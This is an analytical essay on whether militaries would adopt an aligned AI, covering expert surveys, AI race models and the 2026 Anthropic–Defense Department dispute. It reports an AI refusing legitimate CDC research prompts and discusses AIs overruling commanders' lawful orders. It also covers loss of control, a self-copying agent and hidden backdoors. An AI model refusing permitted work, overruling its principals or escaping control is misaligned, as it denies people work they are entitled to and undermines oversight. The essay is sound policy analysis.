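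Respondents' median guess for when AI would have human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains was 2032. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release, wrongly reports the 33% median as the share of respondents who expected to lose control.

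Most respondents did not equate a loss of control with human extinction. An AI agent that copied itself onto other people's servers, for example, could count as outside human control even if it did little damage. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1%. These professionals may be less worried about extinction than AI researchers are, but comparing the two surveys can't establish this because AI Impacts asked a broader question.

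IST claims that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept in return for AI leadership, but this figure covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 25 people (45%) chose a higher range for the risk than for the limit. Another 16% chose the same range for both, so some of them could have thought the risk was below their limit, for example 1% against 4%. The safest conclusion is that 25 of the 111 respondents thought the risk exceeded what society should accept.

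The respondents worried mainly about people misusing AI and about human command. Misuse by adversaries was among the top three threats for 72%, and 39% named the gradual handover of human agency to AI. In warfare, one of the three greatest concerns for 62% was that AI would speed up decisions until human commanders could not keep up. Almost all (96%) wanted only humans to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a Senate committee approved a similar rule in July 2026.

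In their written answers, a smaller group raised the friendliness problem more directly. They described systems that behave unexpectedly because their objectives are misaligned, and thought their profession underrated the danger. Others denied that AGI was a useful idea for policy.

Hegseth ranks speed above alignment, which is further than most respondents would go. When asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 29% favoured speed, 32% favoured safety and 38% wanted a balance. Only 2% strongly prioritised speed. The survey closed before the break-in at Hugging Face became public, so their answers were not a reaction to it.

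### Commanders and programme managers

A ship's captain may use an AI system without ever having heard of the alignment literature, even if the specialist in Washington who wrote the policy behind it knows that literature well. Nobody knows how many captains have heard of it. Before its own survey, IST knew of no public data on how the national security community sees advanced AI, and that survey mostly reached specialists.

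Many of those specialists thought the national security community underestimated how fast AI was improving, and some complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." These are impressions of other people, like Pei Wang's remark about AGI researchers, but the specialists work with the officials they describe.

Some officers clearly know the subject. Hopkins (2022), then a serving major, treated superintelligence as a military revolution in *Singularity Race*, a thesis for the US Army's staff college. The Marine Corps University has published *The Singleton Paradox*, an article about an AI that could take over central decision-making for whole societies, and *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, which describes human operators falling behind faster AI systems. So the idea has reached military colleges, but a few publications cannot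 show how many of their students or graduates have come across it.

Programme managers, who buy and field the systems, receive a clearer message about speed. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for these managers by Courtney, a navy lieutenant, begins with the department's "unambiguous mandate for wartime speeds of AI adoption". A manager might have read about misaligned AI at staff college and worry about it. But if her superiors ask every month how quickly her project is moving, and never ask about the system's goals, her work will look the same as that of a manager who has never heard of the problem.

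Commanders may not need to understand the danger if they listen to someone who does. Readers of *Snowdenizing UFAI* debated this using the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. One reader thought the project's military managers could not have judged such a calculation and would have treated it as a technical obstacle. If the scientists had concluded that the test was too dangerous, he expected the managers to resist but eventually accept that conclusion. He also guessed that if someone had simply given the government a probability of disaster, it would have stopped only above some threshold between 1% and 10%.

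### AGI projects with military ties

The Manhattan Project's scientists worked for the military, but most of the people who build advanced AI work for private companies. Surveys of AGI projects by Baum (2017) and by Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020) also recorded military connections, but they relied on published information, so they could not have found a secret project of the kind the pledge's author feared. A known connection can also mean very little, because a university group may have a grant from a defence research agency without any officer directing its work or asking what goals its system would have.

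By 2026 the US military's most important connection to the companies trying to build AGI was as their customer. Hegseth's department gives its staff access to leading commercial models through GenAI.mil. In his memorandum, Trump allowed agencies to develop AI internally, but told them to make the most advanced commercial models widely available without delay.

This changes who needs to understand the friendliness problem, because a model acquires much of its behaviour while the company trains it. The military can test the finished model, but many of IST's respondents thought the government could not do so properly on its own. If the department fields new models within 30 days of release, as Hegseth ordered, it will have to rely heavily on the companies for what it knows about the models' goals.

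## Whether a military would adopt a friendly AI

Suppose researchers worked out how to build a friendly AI, convinced other specialists that the design was sound, and offered it to the US Department of Defense. The department could use the design or reject it in favour of a faster one. It could also keep the parts that stop an AI from killing its operators and drop the parts that make it good for everyone else.

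### Why commanders might want it

Commanders have a selfish reason to want a safe design, because an AI that exterminated humanity would kill them too. The opening post of *Snowdenizing UFAI* predicted that a military bureaucracy would probably ignore or suppress warnings about unsafe AI. A reader replied that officials may ignore a problem that affects only other people but will take more care over one that could kill them.

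The same reader feared that AI developers would check very carefully that switching on their AI would go well for themselves, but less carefully for people outside their own group. Self-interest gives a military good reason to want an AI that doesn't kill everyone. But a friendly AI would also value a foreign villager's life as highly as a soldier's, and a military would need some other motive to want that.

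A military may also find it easier than a company to wait. It doesn't have to sell a product before its money runs out, and it can hide how far a project has progressed. One participant in the discussion argued that the United States should have chosen the Manhattan Project's staff more carefully, even if that delayed the bomb by several years, because the project greatly helped the Soviet Union build its own. Another thought that people exaggerated the role of spies and that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them.

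However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy also keeps out specialists who might find a mistake in the design.

### The atmosphere and the reactor

The best historical evidence that a military would take an extinction risk seriously comes from the Manhattan Project. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft on races between states, describes how physicists met secretly at Berkeley in the summer of 1942 to discuss the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, realised that a bomb might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

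His colleagues looked into it. Arthur Compton thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Three of the project's scientists summarised the calculations in a 1946 report. They found that a heated part of the atmosphere would lose energy through radiation faster than nuclear reactions could supply it, however hot it became, so the fire would not spread.

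*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* cites an interview, published by the novelist Pearl Buck, in which Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated risk was slightly lower. It is hard to see how any calculation could have produced such a figure, but Compton apparently never corrected her account, so he probably would have accepted a risk of about that size but no more.

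By that standard, hardly anyone would launch an advanced AI today. The median answer in the fourth AI Impacts survey was a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, about 33,000 times Compton's limit. Even the lowest threshold the LessWrong reader guessed for a wartime government, 1%, is about 3,300 times that limit.

But the project's record is less reassuring than Compton's words. Stafford and colleagues write that the physicists remained worried until the first test in July 1945 and carried it out anyway. Fear of a German bomb had helped drive the work, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test. The war with Japan was still going on.

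Compton cared about safety, but he was less cautious about a smaller danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts how he let Enrico Fermi build the first artificial nuclear reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field, though he knew that a runaway reaction in the middle of the city would be a disaster. He did not ask the university's president for permission, because he expected a refusal, and later wrote that "this answer would have been wrong".

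The atmosphere check was also much easier to accept than a friendly AI would be. Physicists could do the calculations while engineers kept building the bomb, and the answer allowed the project to go ahead. Nobody knows what the US government would have done if the physicists had found a 1% risk, or if the only safe bomb had taken three more years to build.

Even a cautious government cannot control what others do. In *Snowdenizing UFAI*, someone imagined ten governments that each accepted a 9% risk of extinction, and put the combined risk at 90%. If the risks were independent, the correct figure would be 61%. Another reader objected that the first superintelligent AI, friendly or not, would stop a second group from trying, so the total risk would be only the first project's 9%.

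In that case, much depends on who develops AGI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone. It notes that the 72 AGI projects counted in 2020 were spread across 37 countries. Several of the projects dismissed safety concerns.

### How a race erodes safety

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A military in such a race has to consider how much its precautions help its rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem.

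In the model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it dislikes losing. A team with an e of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

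Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − d. Winning in this way would be worth at most s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as:

s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e

The leader can therefore be as safe as d/e, but if it takes any more care, its rival will cut corners to get past. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses:

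s = min(1, d/e)

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. Both teams want to avoid disaster, and the second team never cuts corners. The leader takes the risk because it knows the second team would cut corners if the leader were more careful.

Compton's preference for Nazi rule over extinction implies an enmity (e) below 1, but such a preference offers little protection in the model. If e falls from 1 to 0.9, the leader's safety rises only from 0.20 to 0.22. A commander could think defeat is better than extinction and still run an enormous risk of extinction to avoid defeat.

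The model also tests the idea that secrecy makes a military project safer. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
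| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Hiding a project's progress from a rival makes no difference in the first column and helps somewhat in the second. A race is safest when teams don't know even their own strength, but a military can't create that condition by classifying documents. When teams are less hostile and skill matters little, sharing information can be safer than hiding it. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need to reach an agreement.

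### If safety cost less

In the model, a team loses one unit of score for every unit of safety. A design that someone else had already worked out might cost less than that. The following step is an extension and does not appear in the paper. Let k be the cost of a unit of safety, so that a team's score is c − ks. To overtake, the second team must now give up d/k of safety, and the same reasoning gives:

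s = min(1, d/(ke))

For a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the results are:

| Cost of safety, k | Leader's safety, s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

If safety precautions slow a team only a fifth as much as originally assumed, a leader with a long enough lead can be completely safe even when the two sides are as hostile as the model allows. This is the best theoretical reason to expect a military to adopt a friendly AI, since the two sides don't have to become less hostile. But if µ is 1, the lead is shorter than 0.2 in 36% of races, and the leader in those races still cuts corners. Averaged over all races, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 19%.

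The number k combines money and time, which *To regulate or not* (2019) treats separately. In that model, developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and also progress more slowly than those who don't. A rich military can bear the expense more easily than the delay. A friendly design that cost an extra $10 billion but took no longer to build might have a k close to zero, while one that took three more years could have a high k even if it were cheap.

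Safety improvements might also encourage recklessness. In Stafford and colleagues' model, two states decide when to deploy a risky technology, and whether to deploy a powerful version or a weaker one that they understand better. If researchers make the powerful version somewhat safer, a state that would have chosen the weaker one may switch, and the total risk can rise. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk, and hostile states reach that level sooner. The extension above does not produce this increase in risk, because teams in it cannot choose how powerful an AI to build.

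### What the race model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications. Real teams would be unsure of one another's capabilities, might dislike some rivals more than others, and would adjust to one another over time instead of going straight to the final outcome.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* raised a different problem. Developers have to make an AI safe in at least some respects for it to work in the real world, so safety is not purely a drawback. An admiral will pay to fix a missile that hits his own navy's ships, even if he has no rival. The model fits better when the danger appears only after an AI has become very powerful, because a team can skip the precautions and still have a system that performs well in every test.

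The model also treats enmity as fixed, although it should depend on what the winner builds. Losing to an AI that obeys a rival's generals could be terrible, but losing to one that is good for all humanity would harm the loser much less. If such a design lowered e from 1 to 0.2, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could be completely safe even at the original cost. But the rival would have to believe that the AI was friendly, and a secret military project would find that hard to prove.

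*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing puts the racer in more danger, that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, a selfish state that understood its interests would slow down and have time for a safe design. But leaders act on what they believe their interests to be, and in his memorandum of January 2026 Hegseth ranked the risk of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment".

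People may also race for reasons other than a calculation of their interests. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but gradually raised the chooser's risk to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players' attitudes to risk did not fully explain their choices, because early habits, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also encouraged unsafe development.

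A game is weak evidence about how militaries would act in a war, and the players risked only their own winnings. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a military that has fallen behind would let its rival win, as the second team does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Stafford and colleagues also find that when enmity is high, a capable state that is somewhat behind may cut corners on safety that it would not cut if it caught up.

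### Whether safety can be added later

The argument so far assumes that a military can choose a safe design when it needs one. Yudkowsky doubted this in a 2013 conversation about strategy, published as MIRI (2014). He had "never held out much hope" of approaching an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and showing its staff results they could use to make their AI safe. He thought the project would need to have worked from the beginning with far more concern than he saw in AI projects at the time.

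Luke Muehlhauser, also of MIRI, compared the problem to autopilot software. Engineers who need guarantees about a system's behavior choose a very different structure from those who just want to get it working with little effort. He expected the fastest route to AGI to be a jumble of machine-learning methods and narrower programs, which would look nothing like a system designed for safety.

Yudkowsky accepted that a friendly AI could use some parts from an ordinary one. When Dario Amodei asked about a vision program that Google might sell within 10 or 20 years, Yudkowsky was broadly willing to include a well-understood program that only formed beliefs about what was in front of it. He worried much more about the parts that choose actions or rewrite the AI's own code, since an error there could permanently change its goals. He didn't trust testing to find every such error, because a system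 that has worked 10,000 times in simulation still hasn't been tried in the real situation.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt was not convinced that developers had to build in safety from the start. He thought that the more technical work safety researchers did, the later developers could add the results. Adding them early would require the least technical work but much more persuasion. He also thought that an AI brittle enough to fail disastrously outside its tests would probably not work very well in the first place.

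Developers of today's language models do much of their alignment work after pre-training, which is closer to Steinhardt's view than to Yudkowsky's. But people can still test and retrain these models, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about an AI that could rewrite itself and was far more intelligent than the people checking it. The success of current methods therefore does not settle the disagreement between Steinhardt and Yudkowsky.

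If Yudkowsky was right, a military that orders the fastest design and plans to add safety later has already rejected friendly AI, perhaps without anyone realizing there was a choice. In the extended model, k is low at the start of a project and may be impossibly high by the end. Since the US military mostly buys finished commercial models, the companies make the early choices for it. If Steinhardt was right, research outside the military can make friendly AI easier to adopt late, and the department could benefit from that research even if it didn't order or understand it.

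A partial solution might also discourage a military from looking for a complete one. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *AI Risk and Opportunity* made a similar point about guidelines for AI that only answers questions. Developers who believed that following the guidelines dealt with the "safety issues" could be worse off than if they had never heard of the problem, because they would think they had solved it. A defence ministry might likewise think it had solved the problem by installing an off switch and testing it every month.

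### An AI that might refuse orders

An AI that was good for all humanity would also be good for the enemy. It might plan the defence of a port, then refuse to bomb the city the attackers came from. A commander cannot easily rely on a weapon that may stop halfway through an operation, and an enemy who knew its limits could exploit them by moving a headquarters into a hospital. Threats would also lose force if everyone knew the AI would never carry them out.

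A general and a villager both want to avoid extinction, but their interests may conflict over whether a military should adopt a friendly AI. A state racing for a decisive military advantage would have to give up part of that advantage if it adopted an AI that decided for itself when to use force.

Many armies already require soldiers to disobey clearly unlawful orders, such as an order to shoot prisoners. An AI that refused only those orders would do what the law already expects of soldiers. It could also be fully useful in the large part of military work that gives it little reason to refuse, such as repairing aircraft or treating the wounded. Adoption becomes harder if the AI also refuses lawful attacks that it judges to be wrong. A commander might tolerate an AI that refused one order in a thousand if a military lawyer would have blocked the same order, but not an AI that refused one in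 ten orders that the lawyer had approved.

Eray Özkural asked on LessWrong why anyone would want moral individuals in "an enterprise that is fundamentally immoral". He regarded all war as murder and wanted people, not AI, to remain in charge. On his view, a friendly military AI is almost a contradiction in terms. Someone who thinks a country may defend itself against invasion can reply that a friendly AI might willingly help the defender and refuse to help only the invader.

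Selective adoption therefore seems the most likely of the possibilities at the start of this section. A military has strong reasons to want an AI that obeys its commanders and does not kill its own side, but much weaker reasons to want one that can overrule those commanders. The US Department of Defense's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use suggests that the department objects to being restrained even by a human supplier.

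### What specialists expected

In March 2009, researchers surveyed 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on AGI in Washington. They asked how likely the first AGI able to pass the Turing test was to harm humanity. An AI passes the test if people take it for a human in conversation. The participants gave separate estimates for an AGI built by the US military, by a for-profit company and by an open-source project.

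*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that the answers "diverged wildly". Four participants saw more than a 60% chance of a bad outcome whoever built the AGI. Only four gave the same estimate for all three builders, so most thought the builder mattered, but they disagreed on how. Some feared the AGI itself, and others feared how its owners would use it. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* also reports a lack of consensus, and notes that people who attend an AGI conference probably expect AGI unusually soon.

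Most of these specialists also doubted that massive funding would bring AGI much closer, and several preferred modest grants to many groups over a crash programme like the Manhattan Project. If they were right, a military could not gain a lead just by spending more. Companies have since spent enormous sums on computing power, which suggests that money matters more than the specialists thought.

For *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) asked participants at an Oxford conference in January 2011 who would build human-level AI first. They received 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. Respondents considered industry, academia and the military the most likely builders, with no statistically significant difference between the three. One pointed out that military AI draws on industry and academia, and Sandberg and Bostrom presumed that a state would quickly take over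 any breakthrough that looked strategically important.

By the end of 2026, companies were clearly ahead and this takeover had not happened. The survey found no significant link between expecting the military to come first and expecting a bad outcome, but with 35 answers it could have detected only a strong one. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt".

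Some people concerned about AI have preferred that the military develop it. One commenter in *AI Risk and Opportunity* wanted military development to have priority over commercial and academic work, if possible, but gave no reason. One possible reason is that a government that merged many projects into a single military one would reduce the number of competitors. In the race model, when nobody knows anyone's capability and both µ and enmity are 1, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams and 50% with two.

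But militaries may be more hostile to one another than companies are. Five companies with an enmity of 0.4 run the same 50% risk as two militaries with an enmity of 1, and the companies are safer if their enmity is any lower. A military monopoly would also last only while the military kept its secrets. Another participant in the discussion observed that armed forces and their contractors did not seem to protect their networks any better than other organisations.

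### Who would do the work

A military that wanted a friendly AI would need researchers who understood the AI safety problem and were willing to work on weapons. Özkural thought that few engineers worried about working on weapons. He had met many good engineers at military firms, and none had raised an ethical question with him. In AI and robotics, he saw people cheer whenever someone mentioned military drones. He urged AGI researchers to have no dealings with the military.

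Özkural's impression is weak evidence about researchers in general. People who object to weapons rarely take jobs at firms that make them, so the engineers he met were a self-selected group. They may also have kept quiet out of caution rather than indifference. He saw the same lack of interest among people who analysed data for civilian companies, which suggests that military work was not the cause.

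There is better historical evidence that researchers will work for a military when they believe in its cause. Participants in *Snowdenizing UFAI* recalled that Leo Szilard understood the danger of atomic bombs before anyone had built one, and that many physicists had strong ethical convictions. Yet most leading scientists did not refuse to join the Manhattan Project. A few, such as Joseph Rotblat, left, and others campaigned against nuclear weapons afterwards. One participant thought the war against Hitler had persuaded even habitual rule-breakers to serve.

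The same participant noted that German Jewish scientists had worked for Germany in the First World War, while refugee scientists worked for the Allies in the Second. A government can therefore lose its best researchers through its own conduct. The loss matters most while only a handful of people can advance the field, and less once ordinary scientists can do the work.

If the researchers most worried about AI followed Özkural's advice, a military could still get a design for a friendly AI from published papers. It would then have to build the system with people who were less worried, and who might not notice if they left out something important.

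## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense told Anthropic to remove its last two limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a risk to national security. The dispute is the closest case to a test of how a military treats an AI with limits that the military did not choose.

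Much of the public record comes from the lawsuits that followed, above all from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, ruled mostly for Anthropic, but the two sides agreed on nearly all the facts she set out.

### From contract to ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that four American AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the department in July 2025 worth up to $200 million each.

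Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed, for example, the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always banned two uses: the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons kill without a person deciding to.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms by email with Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer. In January Pete Hegseth's strategy memorandum made "any lawful use" the rule for all the department's AI contracts.

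Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the department did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but added that many other suppliers had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", treating it as a danger to the country, or he might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

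Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

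The department had given itself six months to replace Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

### The case for "any lawful use"

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his view, the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, not "unelected tech executives". This is a serious argument even for someone who supports both of Anthropic's limits. A supplier that can forbid lawful surveillance could also forbid help to an ally it disapproved of, and voters could not remove its board. Amodei accepted part of the argument, writing that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

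The department also wanted tools that would work when it needed them. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. A commander facing incoming missiles may have only minutes to act and would not want to wait for a company's approval.

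Michael's other, weaker example was an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin found no evidence that the company tried to stop that use, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to it.

In November, Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That is a much broader ban than the two limits in the court record.

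### Anthropic's two objections

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because Claude was not good enough for them. Amodei told Michael that the company based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. Harris and Cho quote Anthropic's statement that using current models in fully autonomous weapons "would endanger America's warfighters and civilians".

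Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because it considered this a violation of fundamental rights. It also argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an analyst could already buy one person's location records, but an AI could combine the movements, purchases and messages of a whole city. If the law does not yet cover this, a promise to obey the law gives little protection.

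A more reliable model would remove Anthropic's objection to weapons, so the company could have changed its mind about them without giving up any principle. It would not remove the objection to mass surveillance, because a better Claude would make such surveillance more effective and, in Anthropic's view, worse. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found the limits unacceptable.

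### What the other laboratories accepted

Hours after the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply AI to the military. Amodei told his staff in a memo, which later leaked, that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater". His remark is weak evidence of how much the layer restrains anyone, because he was a competitor who had just lost the department's business and Lin's order does not reproduce OpenAI's terms.

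Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the department had also agreed to use models from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Hegseth's January memorandum was a general order that covered their contracts too, so these companies presumably accepted some version of "any lawful use". They could still have negotiated additions to the clause, as OpenAI seems to have done.

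Some OpenAI and Google employees sided with Anthropic. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief they wrote in a personal capacity. The agreements a company signs therefore do not always reflect what the people who build its models believe.

If the department keeps only suppliers that accept every lawful use, the effect would resemble the adverse selection among researchers that critics of the 2013 whistleblower pledge predicted. The remaining companies may train their models just as carefully, but their contracts would give them fewer grounds to object.

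### A promise and a trained refusal

Lin's order describes three kinds of protection in Claude, and they work very differently in the military version.

| Protection | How it works | On the department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene | It records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
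| Usage policy | The customer promises not to use Claude in certain ways | Anthropic cannot enforce the promise by technical means |

Suppose an officer tells Claude Gov to search the phone records of ten million Americans for signs of disloyalty. The usage policy forbids this but cannot stop the search, and Anthropic would not find out because it cannot see what the department types. But if Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such requests, Claude would probably refuse this one even if the ban were deleted from the contract.

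The February dispute was about the contract. The department fought over a promise it could have broken without Anthropic knowing, which suggests that officials either intended to keep any promise they made or objected to having to make one. In November, Michael was still complaining about what Anthropic's "terms of service" did not allow.

But officials also worried about what Anthropic might put into the model. In a March memorandum, Michael called Claude a "black box" that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". Government lawyers later argued that, regardless of the contract, Anthropic could secretly alter a future model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". This concern is much closer to the friendliness problem, because the department had noticed that a model's maker can shape the model's values and that a customer may be unable to see them. The department treated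 this as a form of sabotage.

The technical evidence did not support the more dramatic fears. Once delivered, a Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it or switch it off. The government dropped the claim that the company could interfere during an operation, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model on tasks like the ones it will perform. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden change.

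If Yudkowsky's doubts about testing are justified, the department has good reason to worry about values it cannot inspect, but that reason applies equally to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

There is one clear case on record of a limit trained into Claude hindering a government's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its researchers' prompts. Epidemiologists routinely ask questions about dangerous germs that would look suspicious coming from a stranger. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

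### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. One law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system or "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Judge Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that open disagreement about a contract is not sabotage, and that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She added that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

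Anthropic's challenge to the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend the designation. The judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing the military's AI supply from a courtroom in wartime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

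The two courts could reach opposite results because they read the two laws differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require bad intent under the 2018 law. The majority relied on Claude's earlier refusals at one agency and on evidence that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. It thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law required malicious intent as well.

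The majority also gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges thought training Claude was enough to let the company influence it, even though the government no longer claimed that Anthropic could tamper with a copy after delivery.

If the ruling stands, the department can probably exclude any developer's model because it might refuse orders, even if the developer has only good intentions. The department could exclude a friendly AI on the same grounds, since it too might refuse orders.

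On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

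A think tank aligned with Trump backed the department, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant one because it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November. Until the full court acts, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban on Anthropic. Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

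### How far the case tests adoption

The department used Claude for about two years with both bans in place, and Anthropic said it had received only praise for Claude's performance. Such bans don't constrain a military until someone wants to do what they forbid. The dispute began when the department decided, as a matter of policy, that no supplier should set such limits.

It also mattered that the department could buy similar models elsewhere, and its attitude softened when it could not. In April, Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The White House discussed working with the company on it, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department, had begun to deploy it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". A friendly AI might win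 the same kind of exception if it were clearly better than its rivals, but if it were only as good, it would have to compete with models that always obeyed.

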